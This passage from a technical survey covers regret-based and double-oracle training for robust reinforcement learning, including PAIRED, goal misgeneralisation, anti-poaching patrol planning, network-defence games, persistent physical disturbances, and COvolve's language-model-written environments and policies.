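To measure regret, the designer needs the best achievable return in each environment, which is rarely known. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second policy. The policy that the designer wants is the protagonist, the second policy is the antagonist, and a third network generates the environments. In their maze experiments, each round went as follows:

1. The generator places the robot, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid of 13 by 13 cells.
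2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in this maze.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The generator gets no reward for a maze with an unreachable goal, because both policies fail, and almost none for a maze that both solve. Policies receive more reward for faster solutions, so the generator's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes, so the curriculum doesn't have to be designed by hand.

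Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is minimax-regret if all three networks are at an equilibrium and the antagonist and generator are *jointly* a best response to the protagonist. They treat the antagonist and generator as a single player, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game with regret as the payoff.

The joint condition is essential. In the last table, suppose that the protagonist and the antagonist both play policy 2 and the generator always builds environment 2. The antagonist would score less by switching to policy 1, and the generator would gain nothing by building environment 1, where both players would score 0.2. No player gains by deviating alone, so this is an equilibrium with an estimated regret of zero. But the protagonist's true regret in environment 1 is 0.8, which the generator and the antagonist could expose only by switching together.

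Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. That is true in this example, where both do equally badly. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

Regret still performed better in the experiments. Dennis and colleagues tested the trained policies in hand-drawn mazes, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED's protagonist solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a second difficult maze in 18%. When the generator was rewarded for low return instead, the figures were 10% and 0%, and policies trained with domain randomisation solved neither maze. With the hopping robot, PAIRED kept the task solvable at full adversary strength, and the resulting policy performed better under changes in mass and friction.

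The generator's design mattered a lot. When it instead went through all 169 cells in order and chose what to put in each, the longest routes that the protagonist learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, where neither policy can learn and the regret estimate stays at zero. They also tried giving the antagonist role to whichever of two policies was currently better. This did worse than keeping the antagonist fixed, perhaps because the generator no longer had a constant antagonist to coordinate with.

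### Rare environments and the wrong goal

A simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to navigate well but run to the corner instead of the cheese. This error is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares how average-return and regret training handle it.

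The average return barely reflects this error, just as it barely reflects rare dead ends. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of training mazes, training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. That mouse fails in most mazes if the cheese is usually elsewhere after training.

Regret training rules this out in theory. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy could be optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore under any distribution of mazes. The guarantee requires an adversary that finds the worst maze, although the bound weakens only in proportion to the adversary's error. It also requires the reward to be correct in rare mazes, where designers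 are most likely to have misspecified it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the mouse could confuse the cheese with the corner. In the second, it could confuse the cheese with a dish that usually held it. The third had keys and chests, with few keys in training and plenty afterwards, so the mouse could learn to collect more keys than it needed. They compared domain randomisation with two methods that store high-regret mazes and train on them repeatedly. Robust prioritised level replay finds new mazes only by sampling from the ordinary generator, while ACCEL also edits the stored ones.

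In the corner and key worlds, domain randomisation taught the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish world, 1% was enough. Both regret methods succeeded at 1% in the corner world. ACCEL with exact regrets, which a graph algorithm computed for each maze, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. When its edits could move the cheese out of the corner, it succeeded even if the generator always put the cheese there.

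Without the graph algorithm, the designer has to estimate regret, for example as the highest return achieved so far in a maze minus the current policy's average return. In the world with keys and chests, using this estimate made ACCEL do worse than domain randomisation. The mouse seldom got a high return by chance in mazes with many keys and few chests, so the estimate was too low there and the adversary favoured other mazes.

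### Estimating the best achievable return

Apart from sampling noise, this kind of error can only make the regret estimate too low, because the best return that any known policy has achieved can't exceed the best possible one. If every target $b_j$ is too low by at most $d$, the mixture from the linear program has a worst-case regret within $d$ of the smallest possible. But $d$ may be large. If nobody has found policy 1 in the example above, the target in environment 1 is 0.2 instead of 1.0, and $d$ is 0.8.

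*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines the two regret estimates that replay methods use most. MaxMC subtracts the policy's predicted return from the highest return achieved so far in a maze. It gives a high score only if the policy has already done well there, which is unlikely in the hardest mazes. Positive value loss averages how far the policy exceeded its own predictions, so it favours mazes that turn out easier than expected, almost the opposite of what an adversary should look for.

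Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, looks for mistakes within an episode. Suppose that a robot has a 50% chance of reaching the goal at the start, reaches a junction from which its chance is 90%, and then takes a turn that cuts it to 20%. If the maze has no randomness, another policy could repeat the moves up to the junction and then continue as the current policy usually does. The best possible success rate is therefore at least 90%, and the regret is at least 0.4. In general, if $V(s_t)$ is the policy's expected further return at step $t$ and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, then

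$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0).$$

The practical score replaces $V$ with a neural network's predictions and averages drops like the one from 90% to 20% over many starting points and time spans. The network may overrate impossible mazes, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the policy has never solved. This rule also discards the hardest solvable mazes. That is reasonable during training, but a designer needs those mazes to certify a finished policy.

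Mead and colleagues tested the score on mazes with a locked door, where the robot sometimes has to fetch a key first. Random generators seldom produce mazes in which the key is necessary. Over eight training runs, prioritised level replay did very poorly with either of the old estimates but was the best replay method with the new one. A trained generator, DEGen, did better still. It builds the maze only as it comes into the robot's view, so it gets rewards along the way and can learn which walls caused trouble. Its lead widened as the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 cells to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, but training took about four times as long.

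DEGen also changes the game by generating what lies around a corner based on which way the robot has already gone. A designer who trains a mixture against it therefore faces a stronger opponent than the payoff matrix describes.

### Regret that cannot fall

Even exact regrets can misdirect training. The robot in the earlier example must pick one of three corridors without knowing where the obstacle is. For each obstacle position, some policy always gets through, so the target is 1 in all three environments. The robot's best option is to choose at random, which leaves a regret of 1/3.

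Suppose the environments also include an ordinary maze where the current policy has a regret of 0.30, which training could reduce to zero. The environment player gets more regret from the corridors, so it never chooses the maze, and the policy never improves there. Training in the maze would not change the objective's value, because the largest regret is 1/3 whether the regret in the maze is 0.30 or 0.

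Michael Beukman and colleagues named this problem regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Their method first finds a minimax-regret policy. It keeps that policy's behaviour wherever the robot's observations could have come from the highest-regret environments, then minimises the largest regret over the remaining situations, and repeats. In the example, the robot can see that it is in the maze, so it can learn the way through without changing how it picks a corridor. The final policy has the same worst-case regret as the first one and does better elsewhere.

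Spreading the environment player's choices across environments helps only partly. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the environment mixture, which is highest when all environments are equally likely. The environment player's best reply then gives environment $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{s_j/\alpha}$, where $s_j$ is the regret in that environment. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the maze gets about 15% of the training episodes when its regret is 0.3, 2% when it is 0.2 and 0.3% when it is 0.1, so progress in the maze slows long before the policy has mastered it.

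### A method that provably converges

Monette and colleagues introduced the bonus mainly to prove convergence. PAIRED's theorem describes what happens if training reaches an equilibrium, and with a neural network on each side there is no general reason to expect that it will. Their method, NCC, replaces the generator with a fixed list of environments and a probability for each. If $x$ stands for the policy network's parameters, $y$ for the probabilities and $s(x)$ for the list of regrets, the problem is

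$$\min_x\ \max_y\ \big[\,y^{\top}s(x)+\alpha H(y)\,\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The function of $x$ may still have many local minima, but for any fixed $x$ the best $y$ is unique and easy to approach by small steps. The method updates both sides at once and makes the environment player's steps much larger, so that it stays close to its best reply.

Under these conditions, some iterate comes within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point, a policy that no small change to the parameters would noticeably improve. This takes at most on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps for small $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ can take up to 16 times as many steps. The proof requires a smooth policy network and a minimum probability for every action and every environment. Unlike the double-oracle bounds, the result is local, so a stationary policy may be far worse than the best one. The guarantee also covers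 only the listed environments.

Monette and colleagues relaxed most of these conditions in their experiments. They trained with PPO and, in two of the three test worlds, repeatedly replaced low-scoring environments in a list of 4,000 with newly sampled ones. With ten training runs per method, NCC beat earlier methods on two of the three benchmarks. In simple mazes, where they could compute regret exactly, rewarding the environment player with regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels.

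In XLand-Minigrid, a larger family of grid tasks, exact regrets weren't available, and the payoff that worked best was learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. Learnability is zero for environments that the policy always or never solves and highest at a success rate of one half. It doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable return, but it makes the game no longer zero-sum, so the convergence proof doesn't apply. It also doesn't distinguish environments where the policy could improve from those where it already does as well as possible. If the returns in the earlier example are success rates, policy 2 has a learnability of 0.16 in both environments, although training could raise its success rate by 0.8 in the first and not at all in the second.

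### A double oracle for hidden types

*Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) uses regret within the double-oracle loop. In its game of capture the flag, a Blue team searches for a flag that may be in one of several places, while a Red team knows where it is and defends it. The hidden type is the flag's position. Blue has a rough idea of how likely each position is, but Red may influence the choice.

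The opposition therefore has two parts. Red picks its defence to lower Blue's return, and Nature picks the position to raise Blue's regret, measured against the best Blue policy for that position and defence. Because these aims differ, an ordinary linear program can't find the equilibrium. Aggarwal and How solve an approximate version of the problem and then measure how far the result is from a true equilibrium.

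Nature may move probability freely, except that any group of positions with a total probability of at most $\delta$ in Blue's original estimate must stay at or below $\delta$. This limit keeps Blue from focusing on a position that hardly ever occurs.

A small example with three types and five Blue actions shows how the choice of payoff affects Blue's returns. The original probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and $\delta$ is 0.15, so the third type can have a probability of at most 0.15. Over all the permitted distributions, the regret-based mixture has an average return of 0.735 and a lowest return of 0.435. The mixture chosen for its worst-case return has an average of 0.696 and a lowest return of 0.627. Using regret therefore raises the average by 0.039 but reduces the lowest return by 0.192, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who needs a high worst-case return.

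Aggarwal and How prove that, in a finite game, the regret-based loop ends at an equilibrium of the full game after at most as many additions as there are unlisted strategies. The best responses and restricted equilibria must be exact, and the loop must measure regret against the best policy in the full game. If it measures regret only against listed policies, it can stop too soon. In the earlier example, when only policy 2 is listed, the regret appears to be zero in both environments. Adding policy 1 raises the smallest possible worst-case regret to 0.089, even though the new list is better. In the return game, by contrast, adding a policy never makes the value look worse.

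The neural-network version uses the listed policies anyway, because training a specialist for every flag position would take too much computation. Aggarwal and How illustrate it with a single training run with three flag positions and one fixed Red strategy. Blue earns 1 for a capture and −1 otherwise, and the flag is rarely in the left position.

| Nature's aim | Left flag's probability | Blue's worst-case regret |
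|---|---|---|
| Raise regret | At most 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Lower return | At most 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Raise regret | Any | 1.15 |

The regrets in the table cover only distributions in which the left flag stays rare. In the last row, Nature concentrated on the left flag for 13 of the 14 policies that Blue added during training, and Blue learned little about the other two positions. We can't tell from one run how large these differences usually are, but it shows that the choice of which environments to allow can matter more than the choice between return and regret.

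### Which payoff to use

When the best achievable return is about the same in every environment, the designer should base the environment player's payoff on return rather than regret. Both choices then lead to nearly the same mixture, and using return avoids having to estimate the best achievable return in each environment. A set of mazes is close to this case if the designer scores only success, has checked that every maze has a route, and gives the robot enough information to find it.

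Return is also the better payoff when a low result is harmful in itself. If a robot runs out of power in a mine, the harm is the same even if every other policy would have run out too. A guarantee on regret limits how much the designer loses by not knowing the environment in advance, but the return may still be very low wherever even the best policy does badly.

Regret is preferable when environments differ widely in difficulty or when the environment player can make them impossible. It works best if a planner with full knowledge of the simulator can compute the target returns, as the graph algorithm did for the mouse. If the only target comes from a second policy that is no better than the first, low regret is little evidence that the first policy performs well. MIRROR, a double-oracle method for planning patrols against poachers, also uses regret. SPADE, in which language models generate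 the tasks, uses hints to estimate regret.

A designer can also minimise regret subject to a floor, by requiring the mixture to return at least $f$ in every environment where that is achievable. In the two-policy example, a floor of 0.15 limits the probability of policy 1 to 1/2. The returns are then 0.60 in environment 1 and 0.15 in environment 2, and the largest regret is 0.40. Raising the floor to 0.20 leaves only policy 2, which increases the return in environment 2 by 0.05 but reduces it in environment 1 by 0.40. The designer can see this trade-off before choosing a floor by solving the program for several values of $f$.

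## Results in patrol planning, network defence and disturbed control

The environment player has mostly chosen mazes so far. Researchers have also used the double-oracle loop when the uncertain part of the environment is a poacher, a hacker or a gust of wind. These are harder to simulate than maze walls because the designer has to guess how they behave.

### Ranger patrols against uncertain poachers

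*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) presents MIRROR, a method for planning patrols in a park where poachers set snares. MIRROR divides the area around a patrol post into 25 to 100 cells of one square kilometre. In each period, such as a month, the rangers split limited effort among the cells. The return is the expected amount of wildlife left at the end, after five periods by default.

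Rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares, so patrols probably work mainly by deterring poachers. In the simulator, the probability that poachers set a snare in cell $i$ in period $t$ is

$$\text{logistic}\Big(z_i+\beta\,a_i^{(t-1)}+\eta\sum_{j\,\text{next to}\,i}a_j^{(t-1)}\Big),$$

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The attractiveness of the cell to poachers is $z_i$, and $a_i^{(t-1)}$ is the rangers' effort there in the previous period. A negative $\beta$ means that patrols deter poachers, and a positive $\eta$ means that patrols next door push poachers into this cell. The rangers know only a range for each $z_i$, and the environment player picks the values. With the default range, which is 3 wide, the odds of a snare are about 20 times higher at the top than at the bottom.

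Xu and colleagues based this formula on seven years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. More patrolling in a cell reduced later detected poaching there, while more patrolling in neighbouring cells increased it, so poachers seem to have moved elsewhere instead of giving up. The fitted values of $\beta$ ranged from −0.04 to −0.31, depending on the time periods compared, which means one extra unit of effort cuts the odds of detected poaching by 4 to 26%. The default simulation uses $\beta=-5$, which cuts the odds of a snare by more than 99% as effort rises from 0 to 1. The comparison is rough because the two scales of effort differ, but the simulated poachers look much easier to deter than the real ones. Xu and colleagues also ran the simulation with other values of $\beta$.

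### Searching for parameters and a reference patrol together

In MIRROR, the environment player's reward is the rangers' regret. For a fixed mixture of parameters, the patrol with the highest expected return also has the lowest expected regret, because the best achievable return doesn't depend on what the rangers do. MIRROR trains this patrol with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

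The environment player's search is harder because changing the parameters changes both the rangers' return and the best return they could have had. Training an optimal patrol for every candidate set of parameters would take far too long. MIRROR instead looks for the parameters $z$ and a reference patrol $\hat\pi$ at the same time:

$$\max_{z,\,\hat\pi}\ \big[\,U(\hat\pi,z)-U(p,z)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is the rangers' current mixture. The reference patrol has the same role as the antagonist in PAIRED. But where PAIRED uses separate networks, MIRROR puts $z$ and $\hat\pi$ into one learning problem, with $z$ as an extra input to the patrol's network. Training alternates between updating the patrol, the parameters and both together. The new parameters then go on the environment list, and the reference patrol goes on the rangers' list.

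Xu and colleagues noticed that a patrol DDPG trained for one set of parameters sometimes did worse on that set than a patrol trained for another. To compensate, each pass also trains patrols for several slight variations of the new parameters and adds them to the list. The extra patrols give the equilibrium solver more options. They can also raise the best known return for each set of parameters, which makes the regret estimates more accurate. A bad patrol does little harm, since the solver can give it zero weight.

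### The theorem and the experiments

Xu and colleagues prove that if the loop stops because neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the mixture's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible. They also prove that the loop stops after finitely many passes if the game is finite, or if it meets Glicksberg's conditions and $\varepsilon$ is positive. The proof of the second case uses Adam and colleagues' convergence result. They argue that the patrol game meets Glicksberg's conditions because effort and parameters stay within closed, bounded ranges and the formulas for snares and wildlife are continuous.

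Both results require exact best responses, including an optimal reference patrol for whichever parameters the environment player chooses, and DDPG doesn't provide these. Xu and colleagues also capped the loop at 10 passes to save time, so a run could end before it met the stopping condition. The theorem therefore supports the method's design but doesn't bound the regret of the patrols the method produced.

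Xu and colleagues compared MIRROR with four baselines. One patrolled at random, and another was optimal for the midpoint of every uncertain parameter's range. The third was Pinto and colleagues' adversarial training, and the fourth was a version of it with an adversary that maximises regret. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, averaged over 30 trials. Its advantage grew with the length of the planning period, and it still had the lowest maximum regret with 100 cells and 100 uncertain parameters. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours of computing per plan acceptable, since rangers usually plan once a month.

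The researchers calculated each method's maximum regret using only the poacher parameters and patrols that MIRROR had listed. For each listed parameter setting, they measured regret against the best listed patrol. Every method faced the same lists, so the size of MIRROR's lead shows how much better it handled the poachers it had generated. But the rangers' list included the baselines, and an equilibrium mixture has the lowest maximum regret of any mixture of listed patrols. No baseline could therefore have beaten MIRROR, except through sampling noise or options added after the last equilibrium calculation.

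The measured regret is also only a lower bound on the true regret, since a better-trained patrol might beat the best one on the list and the search may have missed worse parameters. A stronger test would use parameters outside the list and train a specialist patrol for each.

### A learned model of poachers

MIRROR's formula allows only a few patterns of poaching. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces it with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. The network learns to remove noise added to past poaching records. It can then turn pure noise into a plausible number of snares for every cell, given features such as the previous month's patrols. On records from Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 23.46, compared with 24.40 for linear regression. That is only 4% lower,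 so the forecasts still need protection against error.

The method, DiffOracle, lets the environment player choose any distribution of snares whose KL divergence from the model's distribution is at most $\rho$. The payoff is the remaining wildlife, so this is a return game. DiffOracle treats each whole distribution as one option, where the usual loop would list individual snare placements, because a mixture of finitely many placements has no finite KL divergence from a continuous distribution. KL divergence is convex, so any mixture of distributions within the limit is also within it, and the linear program needs no constraint to enforce the limit.

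The environment player's best response has a simple form. If $\mu(s)$ is the model's probability density for snare placement $s$, and $p$ is the patrol mixture, the worst distribution is

$$\tau(s)\ \propto\ \mu(s)\,e^{-\lambda U(p,s)},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ allows a bigger shift towards bad outcomes. For example, if two equally likely placements leave 8 and 10 animals and $\lambda=0.5$, the probability of the worse one rises from 50% to 73%. To sample from this distribution, DiffOracle steers the noise removal towards placements that are bad for the rangers, then reweights the samples to correct for the steering. On the rangers' side, a gradient method adjusts the patrol while keeping total effort within the budget.

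The accompanying theorem guarantees an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but only if the number of samples grows with each pass, so that the thirtieth pass uses over 7,000 times as many as the first. The experiments used 500 samples per distribution in every pass and stopped after 30 passes. The theorem also assumes that the return is smooth and concave in patrol effort, which is false for the experiments' wildlife formula wherever a cell's population reaches its floor of zero. The designers picked $\lambda$ by its performance on validation data instead of deriving it from $\rho$, so the adversary's distance from the model could change from pass to pass.

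Compared with the main baseline, DiffOracle cut average regret by 62 to 74% and worst-case regret by 59 to 79%, across real and synthetic data and two patrol budgets. That baseline combined five patrols that each maximised expected wildlife under the unmodified diffusion model. DiffOracle also beat a method that alternated between improving the patrol and the adversary without solving a game between stored options.

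These tests used records the model hadn't trained on, which makes them more convincing than MIRROR's. But the worst case on real data was drawn from only 31 test cases. Past records also can't show how poachers would have reacted to patrols that never took place.

### Defending computer networks

A poacher model has a few dozen parameters, but an attacker on a computer network can target any combination of machines. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) deals with a similar problem in choosing which security alerts to investigate. The defender can check only some of the alerts, and the attacker, who knows the defender's mixture, picks attacks that are likely to go unchecked. The defender's neural network outputs a share of the budget for each type of alert, rather than choosing among all possible sets of alerts, and the attacker's outputs a probability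 for each type of attack. These outputs are continuous, so DDPG can train both sides. The double-oracle loop stopped in fewer than 15 passes.

The attacker can also see which alerts the defender checked earlier. Tong and colleagues point out that drawing a new policy in every round prevents the attacker from learning anything useful from those checks. But this differs from the rule of one draw per episode. The payoff matrix assumes that each policy runs for a whole episode, so the value computed from it no longer describes exactly what the defender runs.

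*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) introduced a more detailed simulator. The defender can scan, clean, restore or update devices and block connections between them. The attacker can search for devices and exploit their weaknesses. It may also have a zero-day, an exploit the defender doesn't yet know about. The defender then knows only how likely each possible exploit is. The case study was based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The simulated network started with 10 devices, and each episode ran for 30 steps.

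With only 10 devices, an attacker can choose among 1,023 sets of targets. Lanier and Vorobeychik's method, DOAR, considers one device at a time. A neural network called a critic estimates the long-run value of each possible action on that device, and DOAR keeps the five best. It draws one of these at random, favouring higher values, then merges the choices for all devices into a single action. The work grows in proportion to the number of devices instead of doubling with each one. But DOAR can miss two attacks that are worthwhile only in combination, so Lanier and Vorobeychik call the result a better response, which need not be the best one.

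The game isn't zero-sum. The defender earns rewards for work that the network completes, incurs penalties for defensive actions and loses whatever the attacker gains from compromised devices. The table shows average payoffs against the DOAR-trained attacker in games without a zero-day.

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by DOAR | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| None | −38.4 | 1,274 |
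| Scan every 7 days, full reset every 30 | −442.2 | 840 |

The trained defence was best for the defender, but the attacker did better against it than against no defence. The fixed schedule hurt the attacker most but was by far the worst for the defender. In a game like this, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee the defender a worst-case payoff, because an attacker who cares more about causing damage than about its own modelled reward could leave the defender with less than the equilibrium payoff.

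The best defence also depends on rewards that Lanier and Vorobeychik set by hand, such as −0.5 for a scan and +0.3 for cleaning a compromised device. When they increased the reward for completed work or the penalties for defensive actions, the trained defender scanned less. DOAR's success against a few simple, fixed strategies is weak evidence that it reached an approximate equilibrium, though they take it as confirmation. Newly trained opponents would be a harder test.

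### Scaling to 10,000 devices

*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends DOAR to much larger networks. Its method, MetaDOAR, adds a small neural network that scores how relevant each device is in the current state. DOAR then considers only the highest-scoring devices, one in a network of 10 devices and four in a network of 10,000. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them in similar states, but discards those for devices close to any that have just changed.

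MetaDOAR can miss the best action because it ignores most devices. If this lowers long-run value by at most $\Delta$ at any single decision, the total loss is at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives a bound of $100\Delta$. The bound assumes exact long-run values for every action considered, so it leaves out training errors and outdated stored estimates. Lanier and Vorobeychik don't estimate $\Delta$, so the bound doesn't show how close MetaDOAR came to a best response.

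They ran the loop for 10 to 15 passes with two random seeds per method.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5 ± 23.5 | 24.9 ± 24.9 | 50.0 ± 25.0 |
| 100 | 1.50 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.96 ± 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 ± 0.007 | 0.070 ± 0.020 | 0.070 ± 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 |

The figures are average utility per device, and MetaDOAR had the highest average at every size. At 10 devices its lead was well within the error bars, but at 1,000 it scored twice as much as any other method. Several baselines ran out of memory at 20,000 devices.

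What these scores mean for a defender is less clear, because they average over both players. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, which would make the average always zero, but their experiments reuse CyGym's reward structure, which isn't zero-sum. A higher average could therefore come from a more successful attacker. The results are good evidence that the method can handle large networks, but they don't show that it protects them better.

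### Disturbances that persist

The opponent can also be a physical disturbance that acts throughout the episode. Earlier methods for training robust robots usually limited the size of each disturbance but let it change completely from one step to the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that this is unrealistic, since wind that blows southeast now will probably blow in a similar direction a moment later. Their adversary must obey two limits on the disturbance $d_t$:

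$$\|d_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|d_{t+1}-d_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

The second limit, $\bar\epsilon$, is usually set to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so a disturbance at full strength needs at least ten steps to reach full strength in the opposite direction. If $\bar\epsilon$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, it has no effect.

Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, is PSRO with one player controlling the robot and the other controlling a disturbance to its sensors, its motors or both. The payoff is the robot's return, and PPO trains both players. They tested GRAD on five simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. They froze each trained robot policy and trained new adversaries against it from scratch, which is a much stronger test than reusing the opponents from training. They reported the median of ten training runs for each method.

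With persistent sensor disturbances, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. With motor disturbances, its lead on the humanoid was 40% when the disturbances were persistent and 17% when they could change freely. Some of GRAD's advantage may come from extra training. It trained for 10 or 20 million steps, depending on the robot, while the baselines that alternated between training a robot and an adversary trained for 2 or 10 million.

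A test by Liang and colleagues also shows how weak a trained adversary can be. Raising $\bar\epsilon$ gives the adversary more options, so an exact best response would do at least as much damage as before. But when they raised it, newly trained adversaries did less damage to one of the baseline robots. The adversaries missed more damaging attacks that were still allowed, because the looser limit left more disturbances to search through. The adversaries in the main tests may have missed some too, so the true worst-case rewards could be lower than the reported ones.

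GRAD's convergence proof requires a finite number of deterministic policies to add, so it covers only tasks of fixed length with a finite set of actions. It doesn't apply to the simulated robots, because their actions are continuous.

Later work suggests more efficient ways to train against disturbances. The shared episodes used by Bighashdel and colleagues suit this problem because the disturbance acts during the episode. The well-tuned PPO used by Rudolph and colleagues needs no population, though it may not do as well against continuous disturbances as it did in their games.

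### Short runs and chosen ranges

Running the loop for only 10 to 30 passes can be enough. Most of McMahan and colleagues' camera games needed no more, and exact oracles let them confirm that no better reply existed. When replies are trained instead, the loop can also stop improving because training is too weak to find a better one. In MetaDOAR's runs with 1,000 devices, the average payoff levelled off after about three passes, which could mean either that no better reply existed or that training failed to find one.

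A short run also explores very little of a large space. In a park with 25 cells, setting each cell to only the top or bottom of its range already gives over 33 million combinations, while MIRROR searches for at most ten new sets of parameters and adds slight variations of each. This can be enough if the search finds the worst combinations, but the final mixture doesn't show whether it did.

Longer training and more passes would reduce both problems, but they wouldn't correct a badly chosen space of environments. Xu and colleagues chose the width of the ranges for $z_i$ and treated $\beta$ as known within each experiment. Liang and colleagues chose how fast a disturbance may change. In MIRROR's simulator, poachers respond only to the previous period's patrols. Real poachers may remember patrols from several months ago, and no setting of $z_i$ can reproduce that, so including such poachers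 would require rewriting the simulator.

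## COvolve: a language model writes the environments and the policies

In COvolve, the system by Sygkounas and colleagues, a language model rewrites each environment's Python code, so it can add a locked door or a driver who brakes without warning as easily as MIRROR's environment player could change a number. The model also writes the policies, which are also ordinary programs, with no neural network to train.

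### One generation of the loop

Each generation adds one environment and one policy, and the model proposes $K$ candidates for each:

1. Starting from the newest environment's code, the model writes $K$ changed versions. COvolve runs the current mixture of policies in each and keeps the version with the lowest average return.
2. Starting from the policy with the largest weight in the mixture, the model writes $K$ changed versions. COvolve runs them in the new environment only and keeps the one that does best there.
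3. COvolve fills in the new entries of the payoff matrix, with 100 episodes for each pair of policy and environment.
4. The linear program computes the new mixture.

Going from nine pairs to ten adds 19 entries to the matrix, or 1,900 episodes.

COvolve prompts the language model to write an environment that minimises the policy mixture's score, and the prompt lists the mixture's weights. In the navigation and driving tasks, the prompt also includes the policies' code, so the model can look there for a weakness that a trained adversary would have to find by trial and error. The model is not told which policy COvolve will draw for an episode.

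The prompt for a new policy contains the old code and its score. It instructs the language model to make exactly one structural change, such as adding a component or altering the logic of a single method, and not to use random numbers. The draw at the start of each episode is therefore the only source of randomness in the agent's behaviour.

COvolve's maze and navigation prompts require each environment program to produce a different layout in every episode, so an entry in the matrix is an average over many layouts. The worst-case guarantee therefore applies to programs, not to the worst layout a program can produce. If one layout in twenty defeats every policy, the mixture can still score 0.95 in that environment, and the linear program will optimize for lower-scoring environments instead.

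### Replying only to the newest environment

COvolve follows the double-oracle method only in its environment step, which responds to the equilibrium mixture of policies. Its policy step responds only to the newest environment, an approach Lanctot and colleagues call iterated best response. The convergence proof for double oracle therefore wouldn't apply even if the model always wrote the best possible program.

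Suppose there are three environments. For each one, the model can write a specialist policy that succeeds 90% of the time there and never in the other two. It can also write a generalist that succeeds 80% of the time in each environment. In every generation, COvolve compares the candidates in the newest environment and discards the generalist because the specialist succeeds more often there. After three generations, the best mixture of the three specialists guarantees a success rate of only 30%. A double-oracle step would have added the generalist, because it succeeds 80% of the time against an even mixture of the three environments, while each specialist succeeds 30% of the time.

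COvolve's policies probably don't specialise this sharply. Each new policy is a small edit of the one with the most weight, so it keeps most of the abilities that gave that policy its weight. But if an edit helps in the new maze and breaks an ability needed in an old one, the selection step can't detect the damage.

Other researchers have avoided this problem in two ways. *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies in Games* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to write game-playing programs, but asks it to write each new one to play against the equilibrium mixture of the existing programs. A few rounds produced strong players. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) still trains against only the opponent's newest policy, which takes less computation.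 To make up for leaving out older opponents, its method, Mixed-Oracles, transfers what earlier training runs learned about them. Mixed-Oracles needed much less simulation than PSRO and found solutions that were at least as good.

COvolve could use the first approach with few changes to its prompts. After adding the new environment to the matrix, it could score the $K$ candidates by their average return against the equilibrium mixture of environments. Each candidate would need more episodes, but only in environments that have positive probability in the mixture. This scoring would also give an estimate of the upper bound on the game's value, which COvolve currently lacks.

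### Mazes, navigation and driving

Sygkounas and colleagues tested COvolve in three domains. The first is MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds where the agent must reach a green tile. The agent can turn, move forward, pick up or drop a key, and open a door. A locked door needs a key of the same colour, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. The policy receives the whole grid and the agent's position and direction. The environments begin as empty grids and become mazes where the agent must collect several keys in the right order.

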